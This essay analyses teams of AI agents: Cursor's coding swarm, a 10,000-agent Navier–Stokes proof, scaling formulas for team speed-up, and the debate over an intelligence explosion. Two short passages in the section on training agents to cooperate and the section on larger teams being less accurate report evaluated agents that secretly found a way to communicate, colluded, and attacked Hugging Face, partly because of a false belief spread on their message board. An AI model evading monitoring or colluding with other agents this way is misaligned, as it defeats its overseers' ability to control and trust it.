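The experiment is good evidence that coordination affects what a team achieves, but it provides no evidence about whether a team does better than a single agent with the same budget. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* lists costs of $5,153 for Opus 4.8 "solo" and $20,057 for Fable 5 "solo", but "solo" seems to mean that one model filled both roles in the swarm, because Lin presents the code from the Opus run as the swarm's output. Cursor also graded those runs only informally, and Lin draws no conclusions about their quality.

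*Cursor Agent Swarms* points out that Cursor was testing its own product, on a single job. SQLite also comes with an unusually thorough set of tests, so Cursor could tell how much of the database worked. An owner who asks agents for a new kind of program may have no comparable way to check how much of it works.

### Why coordination can outgrow the work

Work is separable if people or agents can do each part without knowing what the others decide. It is interdependent if the right way to do one part depends on choices made in another. The gene reports were almost completely separable until they were merged, while the database's parts constrained each other from the beginning.

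If every part of a job has to agree with every other, the number of links between $n$ parts is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2},$$

because each part has $n-1$ others to agree with, and this counts every link twice. Ten parts have 45 links and 100 parts have 4,950. The job has become ten times as large, but the number of links has grown 110-fold.

Suppose that each part takes one agent 100 minutes, and that each agent spends two minutes coordinating with every other agent. With ten agents, each spends 18 minutes on coordination. With 100 agents, each spends 198 minutes, about twice as long as on its own part. With more than 51 agents, coordination takes more time than the work.

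Mistakes grow the same way. If one link in a hundred has a clash, a job with 10 parts will have at least one clash about a third of the time, and a job with 100 parts will have about 50. Repairing a clash means changing at least one part, which may clash with something else. That could be why conflicts in the old Cursor run kept accelerating.

A hierarchy reduces the number of links. If the 100 workers are split into ten groups of ten, each with a planner, and one chief planner oversees the ten planners, there are 100 links between workers and planners and ten between planners and the chief, 110 in all. At two minutes a link, each worker spends two minutes on coordination and each group's planner spends 22. Even if all the workers within each group also talk to each other, that adds only 450 links. Lin compares this with the economist Ronald Coase's account of why firms exist, in which coordination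 costs grow faster than the work, so organisations settle into tiers of limited size.

Shared records similarly reduce the number of links needed. If 100 agents need to know how the program represents a missing value, each can read the same document once, which takes 100 readings instead of 4,950 pairwise conversations.

The hierarchy removes conversations, but the dependencies that made them necessary remain. If a worker in one group needs something from a worker in another, the request must pass through both planners and the chief. That takes four links instead of one, and details may get lost. A hierarchy therefore works well only if the planners divide the job so that most dependencies fall within a group, or if they settle the remaining questions before the work starts. Cursor tries to do this with its rule that no two pieces may decide the same question.

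The agents at the top can also become a bottleneck. Before the SQLite experiment, Cursor used a team of agents to build a web browser. The programmer Simon Willison describes planners and sub-planners that created tasks for workers, and a judge that decided at the end of each cycle whether the project was complete. An early version also had an integrator to resolve conflicts, but The Decoder reports that it created more bottlenecks than it removed.

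4,950 is an upper limit, since most pairs of parts in a real program have little to do with each other. The number of pairs that affect each other depends partly on what has already been decided. The Decoder mentions another large job, in which 64 instances of a prerelease Fable 5 did most of the translation of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language to another. They wrote more than a million lines in 11 days. Translation is probably easier to divide than writing a program from a manual, because the existing code settles most of the questions two planners might disagree about.

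### How many lines of reasoning?

The gene project had nearly as many lines of reasoning as agents. If the explanation for *Dctn1* turns out to be wrong, the one for *Tsc2* may still be right, and if 5% of the agents had failed, about 95% of the atlas would have been unaffected. All the agents worked on the same kind of question, so this is breadth within one field. The method doesn't require that, and an owner could give half the agents genes and the other half trade disputes without making either group's work harder.

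The database team's reasoning was less broad than its number of agents suggests, because many of the agents' conclusions depended on the same decisions. The agents wrote different pieces of the program at the same time, but a wrong decision about how to store data could ruin the work of every agent that relied on it.

Governments do both kinds of work. Screening 10,000 research papers for promising drugs is largely separable, and anyone with enough chips can do it quickly. Planning a war is more like building the database, because a delay at one port changes what the ships, troops and diplomats should do next. A rival with fewer agents but better coordination might do such work faster. Cursor's new system was faster than its old one while making about a seventieth as many changes.

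## Ten thousand agents on the Navier–Stokes problem

In September 2026, a team of agents about five times as large as the gene project's solved the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how roughly 10,000 agents, running on an unreleased model, found the proof within 88 hours. The problem is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each in 2000. Mathematicians had previously solved only one of them.

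The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid, which they describe as a continuous substance rather than a collection of molecules. For a fluid of constant density with velocity $u$, pressure $p$ and viscosity $\nu$, under an outside force $f$, they are

$$\partial_t u + (u\cdot\nabla)u - \nu\Delta u + \nabla p = f, \qquad \nabla\cdot u = 0.$$

The term $(u\cdot\nabla)u$ represents the fluid carrying its own motion along, which can concentrate energy into ever smaller and faster swirls. Viscosity counteracts this by smoothing the motion. The question is whether a fluid whose motion starts out smooth can reach unlimited speed within a finite time, which mathematicians call a singularity or blowup. In 1934, Jean Leray proved that solutions always exist in a looser sense, which Hindustan Times' *For 90 years, nobody could prove fluid equations always work* compares to tracking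 the fluid patch by patch instead of point by point. Nobody still knew whether the exact description always lasts. The mathematician Terence Tao argued, in a thread quoted by Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem*, that the answer has little practical use because engineers already know how well the equations work.

### A vortex that shrinks to a point

The agents found a fluid flow whose speed grows without limit in a finite time while its total energy stays bounded. OpenAI's 165-page proof, *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes*, starts with a fluid at rest and uses a smooth force to set it in motion. The flow is a vortex in which fluid spirals inward and escapes along the axis.

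Let $\tau$ be the time left before the singularity and $h$ a fixed positive number below 1/100. The radius of the vortex's core shrinks like $\tau^{1/2}$, its height like $\tau^{1/2-h}$, and its highest speeds grow like $\tau^{-1/2-h}$. The core's energy is proportional to its volume times the square of the speed:

$$\tau^{3/2-h} \times \left(\tau^{-1/2-h}\right)^2 = \tau^{1/2-3h}.$$

If $h$ is tiny and the remaining time falls by a factor of 10,000, the speed rises about 100-fold. But the volume falls about a million-fold, so the energy falls about 100-fold.

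Inventing a flow that blows up is easy, because one can define the force as whatever makes the equations balance, but the prize problem requires that force to be smooth. The force needed to sustain this flow would become infinite in the ring where the vortex meets the calmer fluid outside. The proof adds bursts of rapid oscillation in the ring, which move momentum within the fluid and cancel the infinite part. The shape of the vortex and the oscillations have to suit each other. The parts of a finished proof like this depend on one another, as they do in Cursor's database program, but different agents can search separately for a promising approach.

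### From all the open problems to one

OpenAI had been training the new model since 28 August. On 1 September, its researchers heard rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and they set the model to work on all the open ones and a few other important problems. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI divided them into groups of various sizes, and each agent could message others in its group.

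Different groups received different versions of each problem. The official Navier–Stokes problem has four versions, and proving any one of them solves it. Versions A and B are the claims that a fluid with no outside force always stays smooth, in unlimited space and in space that repeats periodically. Versions C and D are the claims that a fluid can break down in those same two settings, possibly with the help of a smooth force. OpenAI gave A and B to some groups and C and D to others, so it did not have to bet on one outcome. (The two sides are not exact opposites, since a fluid might stay smooth when left alone but break down when pushed. The agents proved C and D, which does not settle A and B.)

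OpenAI also gave its agents some easier problems. One concerned the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. After about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents proved that a fluid obeying these equations can blow up even with no outside force. This surprised OpenAI, which decided that Navier–Stokes was now its most promising target. It moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and included the Euler result in their prompts. During the effort, it also switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model.

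At OpenAI's encouragement, the Navier–Stokes groups tried a variety of approaches. OpenAI used Codex, its programming agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and share them with other groups in new prompts. The group that found the proof had received some of these prompts. It finished on 5 September, about 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first agents. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and verifying it.

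The Euler team cannot have started before the first agents did, so its result came about 50 hours into the effort at the earliest. The Navier–Stokes agents therefore had at most about 38 hours to use it.

### How much work was it?

The agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens in solving Navier–Stokes. For a team of 10,000, this comes to

$$\frac{2{,}700{,}000}{10{,}000} = 270 \text{ messages} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{130 \text{ billion}}{10{,}000} = 13 \text{ million tokens}$$

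per agent. These averages are rough. OpenAI gives only the order of magnitude of the team's size, and its totals may include Navier–Stokes groups that did not find the proof.

The agents wrote about 48,000 tokens, enough for a short book, for every message they sent, so most of their effort went into reasoning individually. Ten thousand agents form about 50 million pairs, so if each message went to a single agent, at least 94% of the pairs never exchanged one. On the other problems, the agents sent only one message per 77,000 tokens.

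The total working time was at most

$$10{,}000 \times 88 \text{ hours} = 880{,}000 \text{ hours},$$

or about a century. This is an upper bound because it assumes that every agent worked on Navier–Stokes from the first hour to the last, when many joined from other problems after the Euler result. If all 10,000 had joined after 50 hours, the total would be about 43 years. Both figures also include any time that agents spent waiting for programs to finish.

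In *Noam Brown*, an interview with an OpenAI researcher who works on teams of agents, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) gives a much larger figure, equating 130 billion tokens with 4,000 years of human thought. He assumes a person who thinks for eight hours a day, which works out to about four tokens a second. The agents could work day and night, and would have averaged 41 tokens a second each if they had all run for the full 88 hours. Neither the century nor the 4,000 years is an estimate of how long a good mathematician would have needed. As 许 points out in *88小时抵一个人思考4000年*, agents duplicate each other's work and lose effort to communication and coordination.

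OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*. That is at least a few hundred dollars per agent, which is cheap compared with a mathematician's time but makes the experiment expensive to repeat.

### Training agents to cooperate

AI agents can easily send each other messages, but it is hard for them to use those messages well. Earlier reasoning models had learned to think alone, and messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning. Understanding AI reports that OpenAI now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, gives them messaging tools and encourages them to reach goals together. Brown called this cooperation very difficult to train. He attributed the eventual success mainly to models becoming more general and powerful, and didn't say what else had changed.

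OpenAI builds in as little structure as it can. Many developers have a coordinating agent hand out tasks to sub-agents, which report back. In *OpenAI推理之父最新访谈！数学只是多智能体时代的开胃菜* (程, 2026), a Chinese translation of Patel's interview, Brown objects that two sub-agents with similar tasks usually can't talk to each other, and that a sub-agent that doesn't understand its task must either return it with a question or guess. OpenAI instead lets an agent write to another at any time, and the message appears in the recipient's context.

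Brown remembers one agent announcing that it had found an answer and another replying that it had a different one. They went through each other's reasoning to find the mistake and came to agree. One then told the other agents that it had changed its answer.

Cursor's experience was almost the reverse, since its database team improved under stricter rules. The type of work may explain the difference. Two agents that disagree about a step in a proof can check it, and at most one is right, whereas two planners can disagree about a design when either version would work. Brown considers mathematics fairly easy to divide among agents, web research even easier, and writing a novel almost impossible. The Navier–Stokes run also had more structure than his description suggests, because OpenAI's staff formed the groups, chose their questions and arranged the exchange of ideas between them.

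Training copies to cooperate also makes them more like one system, in that they pursue a common goal. Brown argues that this is safer than training agents to compete and deceive each other, because the developer of 1,000 agents that act as one has to get only one set of goals right instead of 1,000. Some of his colleagues disagree. He suspects that the same training contributed to an attack, made public in July 2026, on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was evaluating each of the agents involved separately, but they found an unintended way to communicate and began working together.

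### Dividing the credit

"I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent," Brown told Patel. He gave most of the credit to the model, which he described as general and very powerful.

The Euler result supports him. A hundred agents worked for 50 hours, which is 5,000 hours of agent time, or about seven months for one agent working without a break. The Navier–Stokes run may have used up to 176 times as much. A modest team was therefore enough for a result that OpenAI had not expected, although on an easier problem.

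Brown's own forecast points somewhat the other way. He had estimated that the difficulty of the mathematics AI can do, measured by how long a human mathematician would take, grows about tenfold each year. On that trend, he expected AI to solve a Millennium problem around 2028. Solving one two years early means solving a problem roughly 100 times harder than the trend predicted AI could manage by then. OpenAI describes a step change in the new model's performance, which could explain the whole gap, but so could a good model combined with an unusually large team of agents.

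Expressing the credit as a percentage is also a problem, because the run may have needed both a strong model and many agents. At 41 tokens a second, a lone agent would take a century to write 130 billion tokens. It might need far fewer, because it would not repeat other agents' work, and Brown says that a team is less efficient than one agent with all the context. But to finish in 88 hours at that speed, the lone agent would have to find the proof with a ten-thousandth of the tokens. The number of agents probably mattered a great deal to whether this model could solve the problem in a week, but little to whether it could ever solve it.

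It is less clear that OpenAI needed 10,000 agents. Understanding AI takes Brown to mean that 1,000 might have done nearly as well. In 程's translation, Brown says only that it would be very hard to know how much 10,000 agents gain over 1,000. OpenAI has not tried the problem with just one agent for comparison, and Brown notes that even this would add only one data point. Repeating the run with several team sizes would cost too much, so he suggests studying teams of 64, 128 and 256 agents first. Until someone makes such comparisons, it is fair to object, as Naam does in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, that we know how many agents OpenAI ran but not what the additional ones contributed.

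The run itself cannot provide the missing comparison, because OpenAI changed the model, the prompts and the number of agents working on the problem while it was under way. A fair test would have to keep the model and prompts constant. Its designers would also have to decide whether the smaller teams start with the Euler result, which would give them the wider effort's most valuable discovery without their having to find it.

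The decisions of OpenAI's staff may have mattered as much as any of this. The staff included the easier problems, recognised the importance of the Euler result, moved the agents and had Codex combine the groups' findings. OpenAI says that the follow-up prompts drew on the agents' own intermediate results, which suggests that people mostly selected ideas rather than supplying them. The blog post *A Modest Proposal* argues that mathematicians should demand a full account of the agents, training data, prompts and timing, as they would for an experiment in another science. Such an account would show how much direction the winning group received.

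OpenAI's effort relied heavily on earlier work by two other mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. The article explains that they had found a way to build blowups from an infinite sequence of layers, each a well-behaved solution. By 2023, they had a blowup for a version of the Euler equations, but with a force that was not smooth. The proof's own survey of earlier research does not mention them.

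It is also unclear whether the run was independent of a rival project. It was prompted by rumours about work by Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who had used AI models to prove blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw this work before its release, but it cannot rule out that data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

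### Wide at first, then narrow

As in the database team, there were fewer lines of reasoning than agents. After OpenAI gave the agents the Euler result and shared insights between groups, many attempts depended on the same ideas. The effort was probably broadest near the beginning, when the groups were working on every open Millennium problem, and it succeeded after OpenAI had concentrated on one of them.

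The early breadth was still useful. The agents wrote about 300 billion tokens across all the problems, and more than half of those tokens went to problems other than Navier–Stokes. Most of that work did not contribute to the proof, but it included the Euler result, which came from about 100 agents. OpenAI used that result to decide what thousands of other agents would work on next.

OpenAI could reassign the other agents by changing their prompts, because all the agents had the same weights, with whatever the model knew about both number theory and fluids. A human number theorist might need years of study to join a project on fluids. A model that knows many fields is therefore valuable to its owner even when every copy is working in the same field, because the owner can choose that field late and change it quickly.

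OpenAI could also neglect the other Millennium problems for a few days without making them any harder. But if a government moved all its analysts to one crisis, the trade talks and border disputes they left behind could get harder, because the other parties would keep acting.

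## What each additional agent adds

OpenAI never found out what the last 9,000 of its agents contributed to the Navier–Stokes proof. Extra agents can help by each attempting the whole problem, so that one may succeed where the others fail, or by dividing the problem to finish it sooner.

### Attempting the same problem many times

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others. All $n$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^n$, so at least one succeeds with probability

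$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If $p$ is 1%, a hundred attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success. Two hundred raise this to 87%, and three hundred to 95%. It seems that an owner with enough chips could almost always get a success from a model that usually fails on any single attempt.

Copies of one model probably share blind spots, so their attempts are not independent. If a model always solves one problem in a hundred and never solves the other 99, it solves 1% of them whether it makes one attempt at each problem or a hundred. Real models fall somewhere between this case and full independence, so an owner can't predict what a hundred attempts will achieve from the success rate of one.

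The owner also has to recognise the right answer. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer but also 1% of the wrong ones. A hundred attempts at $p = 1\%$ then yield, on average, one right answer and about one wrong answer that pass the check. Proofs in Lean and attacks on signature schemes avoid this problem, because software can check the proof and anyone can run the attack, but there is no such test for a draft treaty.

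Without a checker, the agents can vote. If each of 101 independent agents picks the better of two options 60% of the time, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If that rate is 40%, the majority will be right only about 2% of the time.

### Dividing the work

When agents split a problem, some of the work usually has to happen in sequence. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the speed-up from $n$ agents if a share $s$ of the work is sequential and the rest divides perfectly:

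$$\frac{1}{s + (1-s)/n}.$$

With $s = 5\%$, ten agents work 6.9 times as fast as one, and a hundred work 16.8 times as fast. However many agents there are, they cannot work more than 20 times as fast as one, because they cannot divide five hours of a 100-hour job among themselves. The law leaves out the time agents spend coordinating, which can grow faster than the work.

Economists who study research use a different rule, in which a team of $N$ makes progress at a rate proportional to $N^\lambda$. The exponent $\lambda$ measures how parallelisable the work is. Economists call it the "stepping on toes" parameter, according to Understanding AI. Doubling the team doubles its speed if $\lambda$ is 1, but doubling the speed takes four times as many people if $\lambda$ is 0.5.

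At $\lambda = 0.5$, 10,000 agents work 100 times as fast as one, and at 0.7 about 630 times as fast. They also do more work in total. The labour a team needs, compared with a single agent doing the same job, is

$$\frac{N}{N^\lambda} = N^{1-\lambda},$$

which comes to 100 times as much at 0.5 and about 16 times as much at 0.7. The owner is buying speed with labour, and a low exponent makes the price steep.

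Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, estimates that teams of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol have a $\lambda$ between 0.5 and 0.7, which he notes is about the same as economists' estimates for human teams, according to Understanding AI. At those values, a team ten times as large works three to five times as fast, so 1,000 agents would have needed 12 to 18 days to do what 10,000 did in 88 hours.

### Teams of three to a hundred

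Anthropic has published comparisons for three of its models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes teams of three or five agents. One agent leads and submits the final answer, but all see the whole task, have the same tools and can message each other.

The first test, BrowseComp, has 1,266 questions about facts that are hard to find on the web. A single agent with a limit of 10 million tokens per question answered 84.3% correctly. A team of five, with a limit of one million tokens each, answered 85.4% correctly in a fifth of the time. The difference in score could be chance. Anthropic also tried a coordinator that did no searching itself but gave tasks to sub-agents and waited for all of them to report. This arrangement scored 88.5%, a clearer gain, though the coordinator had no token limit.

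The speed-up from the team of five depended on how hard the question was. On questions that earlier Claude models had always got right, the team was no faster than one agent, probably because coordinating took as much time as dividing the work saved. On questions that the earlier models had missed more than half the time, the team was typically about three times as fast.

Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gave results for larger teams. Ten agents scored 93.6% on BrowseComp, compared with about 90.5% for the best single agent. With that gain of 3.1 percentage points, the team made roughly a third fewer mistakes.

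The team of five finished 5.6 times as fast as the single agent, and the team of ten 5.9 times as fast. Five agents that only divide the work of one can be at most five times as fast, so something else must have contributed, most likely the token limits. The single agent could write up to 10 million tokens in sequence, whereas each team member had to stop at one million, and Anthropic timed a team by its slowest member. A team's run would therefore be fairly short whatever its size, which may also be why going from five agents to ten saved so little time.

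ProgramBench allows a cleaner comparison, because Anthropic measured how long each team took to reach the same score. The agents receive a compiled program and its documentation, and have to write a new program that behaves the same way. Three Opus 4.8 agents reached an average of 60% on the hidden tests 1.8 times as fast as one agent did. Five Opus 5 agents were 2.2 times as fast. The implied exponents are

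$$\frac{\ln 1.8}{\ln 3} \approx 0.54 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\ln 2.2}{\ln 5} \approx 0.49,$$

close to the bottom of Ord's range. It would be tempting to stop there and call the estimate confirmed. But Amdahl's law fits the same two results just as well, if about a third of the work is sequential, and it has very different implications for large teams:

| Agents | Speed-up if λ = 0.5 | Speed-up if a third of the work is sequential |
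|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 10 | 2.9 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 3.0 |

Tests with three or five agents can't distinguish between these formulas, and the two results come from different models. Any extrapolation from a small team to a swarm therefore depends mostly on which formula is used.

Anthropic ran Claude Opus 5.5 with up to 100 agents. According to Understanding AI, most of the improvement came from going from one agent to ten, and gains beyond that were much smaller. With two hours to work, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller teams caught up when they had more time. The same thing happened with Opus 4.8 on ProgramBench, where the single agent and the teams ended with similar scores but the team of three got there earlier.

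The additional agents mostly saved time. That may be all that matters to an owner with a deadline, since a solution that arrives after two hours is useless for a decision due after one.

### What the same money would buy otherwise

A team of agents may outperform a single agent only because it has a larger budget. A fair test must therefore include a single agent that uses the same budget to think for longer.

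Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compared single agents with teams on Vibe Code Bench, a programming test. It tested GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, each at medium and maximum reasoning effort. In the teams, a lead agent assigned parts of the task and assembled the results. The teams cost between 1.8 and 5.1 times as much as the single agents. The scores differed by more than chance could explain in only one of the four comparisons, GPT-6 Sol at medium effort. Vals AI concludes that a team can improve performance but that raising a single agent's reasoning effort is an alternative worth considering.

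Extra agents may add nothing on simple tasks. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) compared a team of agents with a single agent on ALFWorld, a simulated household where agents carry out chores through text commands. The researchers improved the agents' instructions by automated search and gave the team and the single agent the same number of calls to the model. The team's success rate rose by 11.2 percentage points and the single agent's by 9.7, a difference of two tasks out of 134. With two to three times as much computation, the team tied with the single agent at 73.9%.

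Teams did better in *Local Work, Global Progress* (2026), where agents had to plan routes that did not collide. A team met the target in 39 of 40 runs, a single agent in 32, and the best of three independent attempts in 31. The team cost $0.23 a run and the single agent $0.16. A typical run took about as long with a team as with a single agent, but far fewer of the team's runs took much longer than usual.

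The result for three attempts is odd. The single agent succeeded 80% of the time. If each of three attempts had that chance, independently, at least one should have succeeded in

$$1 - 0.2^3 = 99.2\%$$

of the runs, or nearly all 40. Either the attempts tended to fail on the same runs, or each was weaker than the single agent, or the selection of the best one went wrong. On a larger version of the problem, extra attempts did help. The best of six met both targets in 16 runs and the single agent in 9, but the team still led with 19.

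The team seems to have done better there because each agent had less to keep track of. Each team member saw only one floor of the map, while the single agent had both floors in its prompt and could change one route at a time. The agents planned their own parts well, and when no step corrected clashes, all of the remaining loss came from interactions between the parts. The problem also suits teams unusually well, because collisions are easy to detect and a floor is a natural unit of work.

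The strongest evidence that teams can do something new is a paper that Microsoft Research and UC Berkeley released on 17 September 2026. Understanding AI reports that the researchers compared teams of agents, arranged in several ways, with single agents that had plenty of time and resources. The teams scored higher on some of the tests, and only a team completed one of the tasks. Teams helped most on long tasks where an agent can check its progress along the way. Understanding AI says it is unclear whether this holds beyond a few examples, but the results at least conflict with the view that a single agent always catches up.

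The findings are easier to reconcile if a single agent can keep track of only so much at once. A team would then only save time on tasks within that limit. On larger tasks, a single agent would lose track and gain little from more time, while a team could continue by dividing the work. This would explain why teams gained nothing on household chores and a good deal on the two-floor map, but nobody has varied the size of one task enough to test it.

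### When a larger team is less accurate

Agents that talk to each other can also do worse as their number grows. Elizabeth Pavlova and Hidenori Tanaka studied how this happens with a simple guessing game (*Flag Game*, 2026). The agents have to identify a country's flag, but each sees only a small piece of it. In the basic version, two agents at a time are picked at random. One tells the other its guess, and the listener adds it to a memory that holds eight messages. After many exchanges, the researchers count how many agents name the right country.

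Discussion improved GPT-4o agents' accuracy over their first guesses at every reported team size, but accuracy peaked at 16 agents and then declined. Small teams often failed by agreeing on a wrong answer. Large teams did this less often and instead split into two camps, one favoring the right country and the other a plausible alternative.

In one game, the flag to identify was France's. The French flag has blue, white and red vertical bands, and the Peruvian flag has a white band between two red ones, so an agent that sees only white and red cannot tell them apart. Four agents did not have enough evidence between them. Sixteen agreed on France. With 64, some settled on France and some on Peru, and further discussion did not resolve the split. Each agent hears from only a few others, so in a large team, enough agents can hold the wrong answer to keep reinforcing it among themselves.

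The best team size of 16 is unlikely to hold in other settings. GPT-4o is an old model, and Pavlova and Tanaka warn against drawing conclusions about deployed swarms from a toy model. Accuracy also depended heavily on how the agents communicated. In a version where every agent could see all the others' current guesses, better instructions on how to weigh them raised accuracy from 54% to 81%. GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 were about equally accurate alone, but teams that mixed them did best because the two models made different kinds of mistakes.

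That last result again raises the question of whether agents' errors are independent. A hundred copies that make the same mistake add little to one, and mixing models is a way to make their errors differ. Conversation makes errors more alike. In the attack on Hugging Face, a few agents came to believe, wrongly, that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify certain solutions. Pavlova and Tanaka say this belief spread through the agents' message board and helped to motivate the attack. Agents that never talk can at least make different mistakes, and research that Pavlova and Tanaka cite found that simple voting can keep improving with more agents even where discussion does not.

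### More researchers, faster progress

By speeding up AI research, additional agents might find better ways to train models, which would make the next model smarter but not the current one. The next model can then do research too, and some people expect this loop to produce an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster.

Whether it would depends partly on what extra researchers contribute. The futurist Ramez Naam sets out what two well-known models assume. In one by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers, which means $\lambda = 1$. Alan Chan and colleagues, whose 2026 paper has Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among its authors, assume that doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast. That corresponds to an exponent of

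$$\log_2 2.6 \approx 1.4,$$

so that researchers would help each other more than they step on each other's toes.

Naam thinks the evidence points to logarithmic returns or worse. Under logarithmic returns, each doubling of the team adds the same amount to the speed of research. The table compares that speed under each assumption, relative to one researcher. In the logarithmic row, the first doubling of the team doubles the speed, which is a generous assumption.

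| Assumption | 100 researchers | 10,000 researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues (λ ≈ 1.4) | 570 | 330,000 |
| Davidson and Eth (λ = 1) | 100 | 10,000 |
| Middle of Ord's range (λ = 0.6) | 16 | 250 |
| Logarithmic | 7.6 | 14 |

The explosion also depends on how fast ideas get harder to find. Suppose the hardware stays the same, and better software lets it run twice as many AI researchers. Research then speeds up by a factor of $2^\lambda$. If the next doubling of efficiency takes $d$ times as much research as the last one, the time it needs changes by a factor of

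$$\frac{d}{2^\lambda}.$$

The loop accelerates if this is below 1. On Davidson and Eth's assumption, that means each doubling must take less than twice as much research as the one before. The limit is 2.6 times with Chan and colleagues' figure and about 1.5 times with $\lambda = 0.6$. So an exponent in Ord's range does not rule out an explosion, but it puts a much lower limit on how quickly ideas can get harder to find.

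Logarithmic returns to adding researchers would rule out a self-accelerating research loop. Going from 1,000 researchers to 2,000 would speed up research by only 9%, and going from one million to two million by 5%. If each doubling of efficiency takes even 10% more research than the last, these speedups are too small to keep the loop from slowing down. The disputed shape of the returns curve therefore matters more than the size of any one gain.

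### Whether Naam's evidence fits his conclusion

The experiments described above support Naam on one point, that most of the benefit comes from the first few agents. But he distinguishes solving problems faster from solving harder ones, and his claim about very weak returns is about harder problems, while the exponent in the growth models is about speed. If a hundred agents finish in two hours what ten would finish later, they have made faster progress, even if both groups end with the same score.

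Because scores also have a ceiling, Opus 5 could have gained at most about 9.5 points on BrowseComp, however many agents it used. A curve that flattens near the top is therefore weak evidence of how the same agents would perform on an open problem. Naam acknowledges that there is less experimental data than he would like and that the returns may change.

Naam's better argument is that more agents may not produce the conceptual breakthroughs he expects an AI system would need to keep improving itself. Many agents can search through settings for a training run, because each setting is a separate experiment with a measurable result, but it's possible that none of them will come up with a new idea. In Epoch AI's trials on its own research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas and stay with their first attempt, which gives his argument some support. If every copy has the same habit, the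 formula for repeated attempts fails for the same reason it does with a model that always solves the same 1% of problems.

Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, takes the opposite view. He considers AI research surprisingly similar to mathematics, where models have succeeded by applying great persistence to many fairly accessible problems. Understanding AI adds that AI research is a long task on which agents can check their progress along the way, the type on which Microsoft and Berkeley's teams did best. Agents in research teams might therefore interfere with one another less than Ord's range suggests.

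Experiments, however, need chips. If 10,000 agents propose experiments and the hardware can run only 100 at a time, most experiments have to wait. Naam reports that OpenAI's token use per researcher grew 124-fold, while experiments per researcher grew only 1.6-fold. Tokens are a rough measure of AI labour, and the extra ones may have improved the experiments without increasing their number. Still, 60% more experiments from 124 times the tokens is far from $\lambda = 1$. Brown, too, doubts that teams of agents will speed up AI research a hundredfold soon, though he doesn't rule out a threefold speedup.

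The exponent $\lambda$ can change. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that the usual case for an explosion is incomplete because it considers how quickly technology supplies more research effort, but not how quickly it improves our ability to use large amounts of effort at once. Cursor's database team is a small example of such an improvement, since better coordination raised its scores without any change of model. Further improvements would move $\lambda$ from today's value, but if they stop, a company could have a million AI researchers and be unable to use most of them.

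### Signs of acceleration inside the companies

AI companies already use their models for research, so their own progress offers more direct evidence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that internal measures do not show AI doubling the pace of development for any sustained period. Anthropic also judges the model far from able to replace its research scientists and engineers. METR (2026), a nonprofit evaluator, examined the same question independently, with tasks that included a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Anthropic describes METR's findings as consistent with its own.

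METR later guessed, in a passage quoted by Noahpinion, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration in Anthropic's progress. This sounds more dramatic than the earlier conclusion but is compatible with it, since progress could be one and a half times as fast, mostly because of AI, and still fall well short of doubling. METR's estimate also relies on private data and Anthropic's own capability index, so outsiders can do little to check it.

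Economists see both forces in the model at work in the wider industry. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, as Noahpinion summarises them, find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of it costs more than the last. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Paul Christiano (2026), who helped invent the training of models from human feedback, instead predicts much faster gains within a year or two, as AI automates its own research the way it has automated mathematics.

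### An experiment that could decide it

The assumptions in the table differ so much that even a crude experiment could distinguish between them. A company could give teams of 100 and 10,000 agents the same open problem, such as making a training method more efficient, and measure how fast each team progressed. The larger team should progress about 570 times as fast as the smaller one if Chan and colleagues are right, 100 times as fast if Davidson and Eth are, 16 times as fast if $\lambda$ is 0.6, and less than twice as fast if returns are logarithmic.

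Running 10,000 agents is expensive, but comparing teams of 10 and 100 would already be informative. The larger team would be ten times as fast with $\lambda = 1$, four times as fast with $\lambda = 0.6$ and 1.8 times as fast with logarithmic returns. Testing more than two sizes would be better, because Amdahl's law and a low exponent give similar results over a small range of team sizes.

Both teams would have to use the same model and have the same total computing power for their experiments. If each new agent brought its own chips, the test would also measure the value of the chips. The smaller team should keep working after the larger one has finished. If it eventually finds an equally good method, the additional agents saved time. If it gets stuck on a worse one, the additional agents contributed something that more time could not replace, and Naam's distinction between speed and ability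 would count against him.

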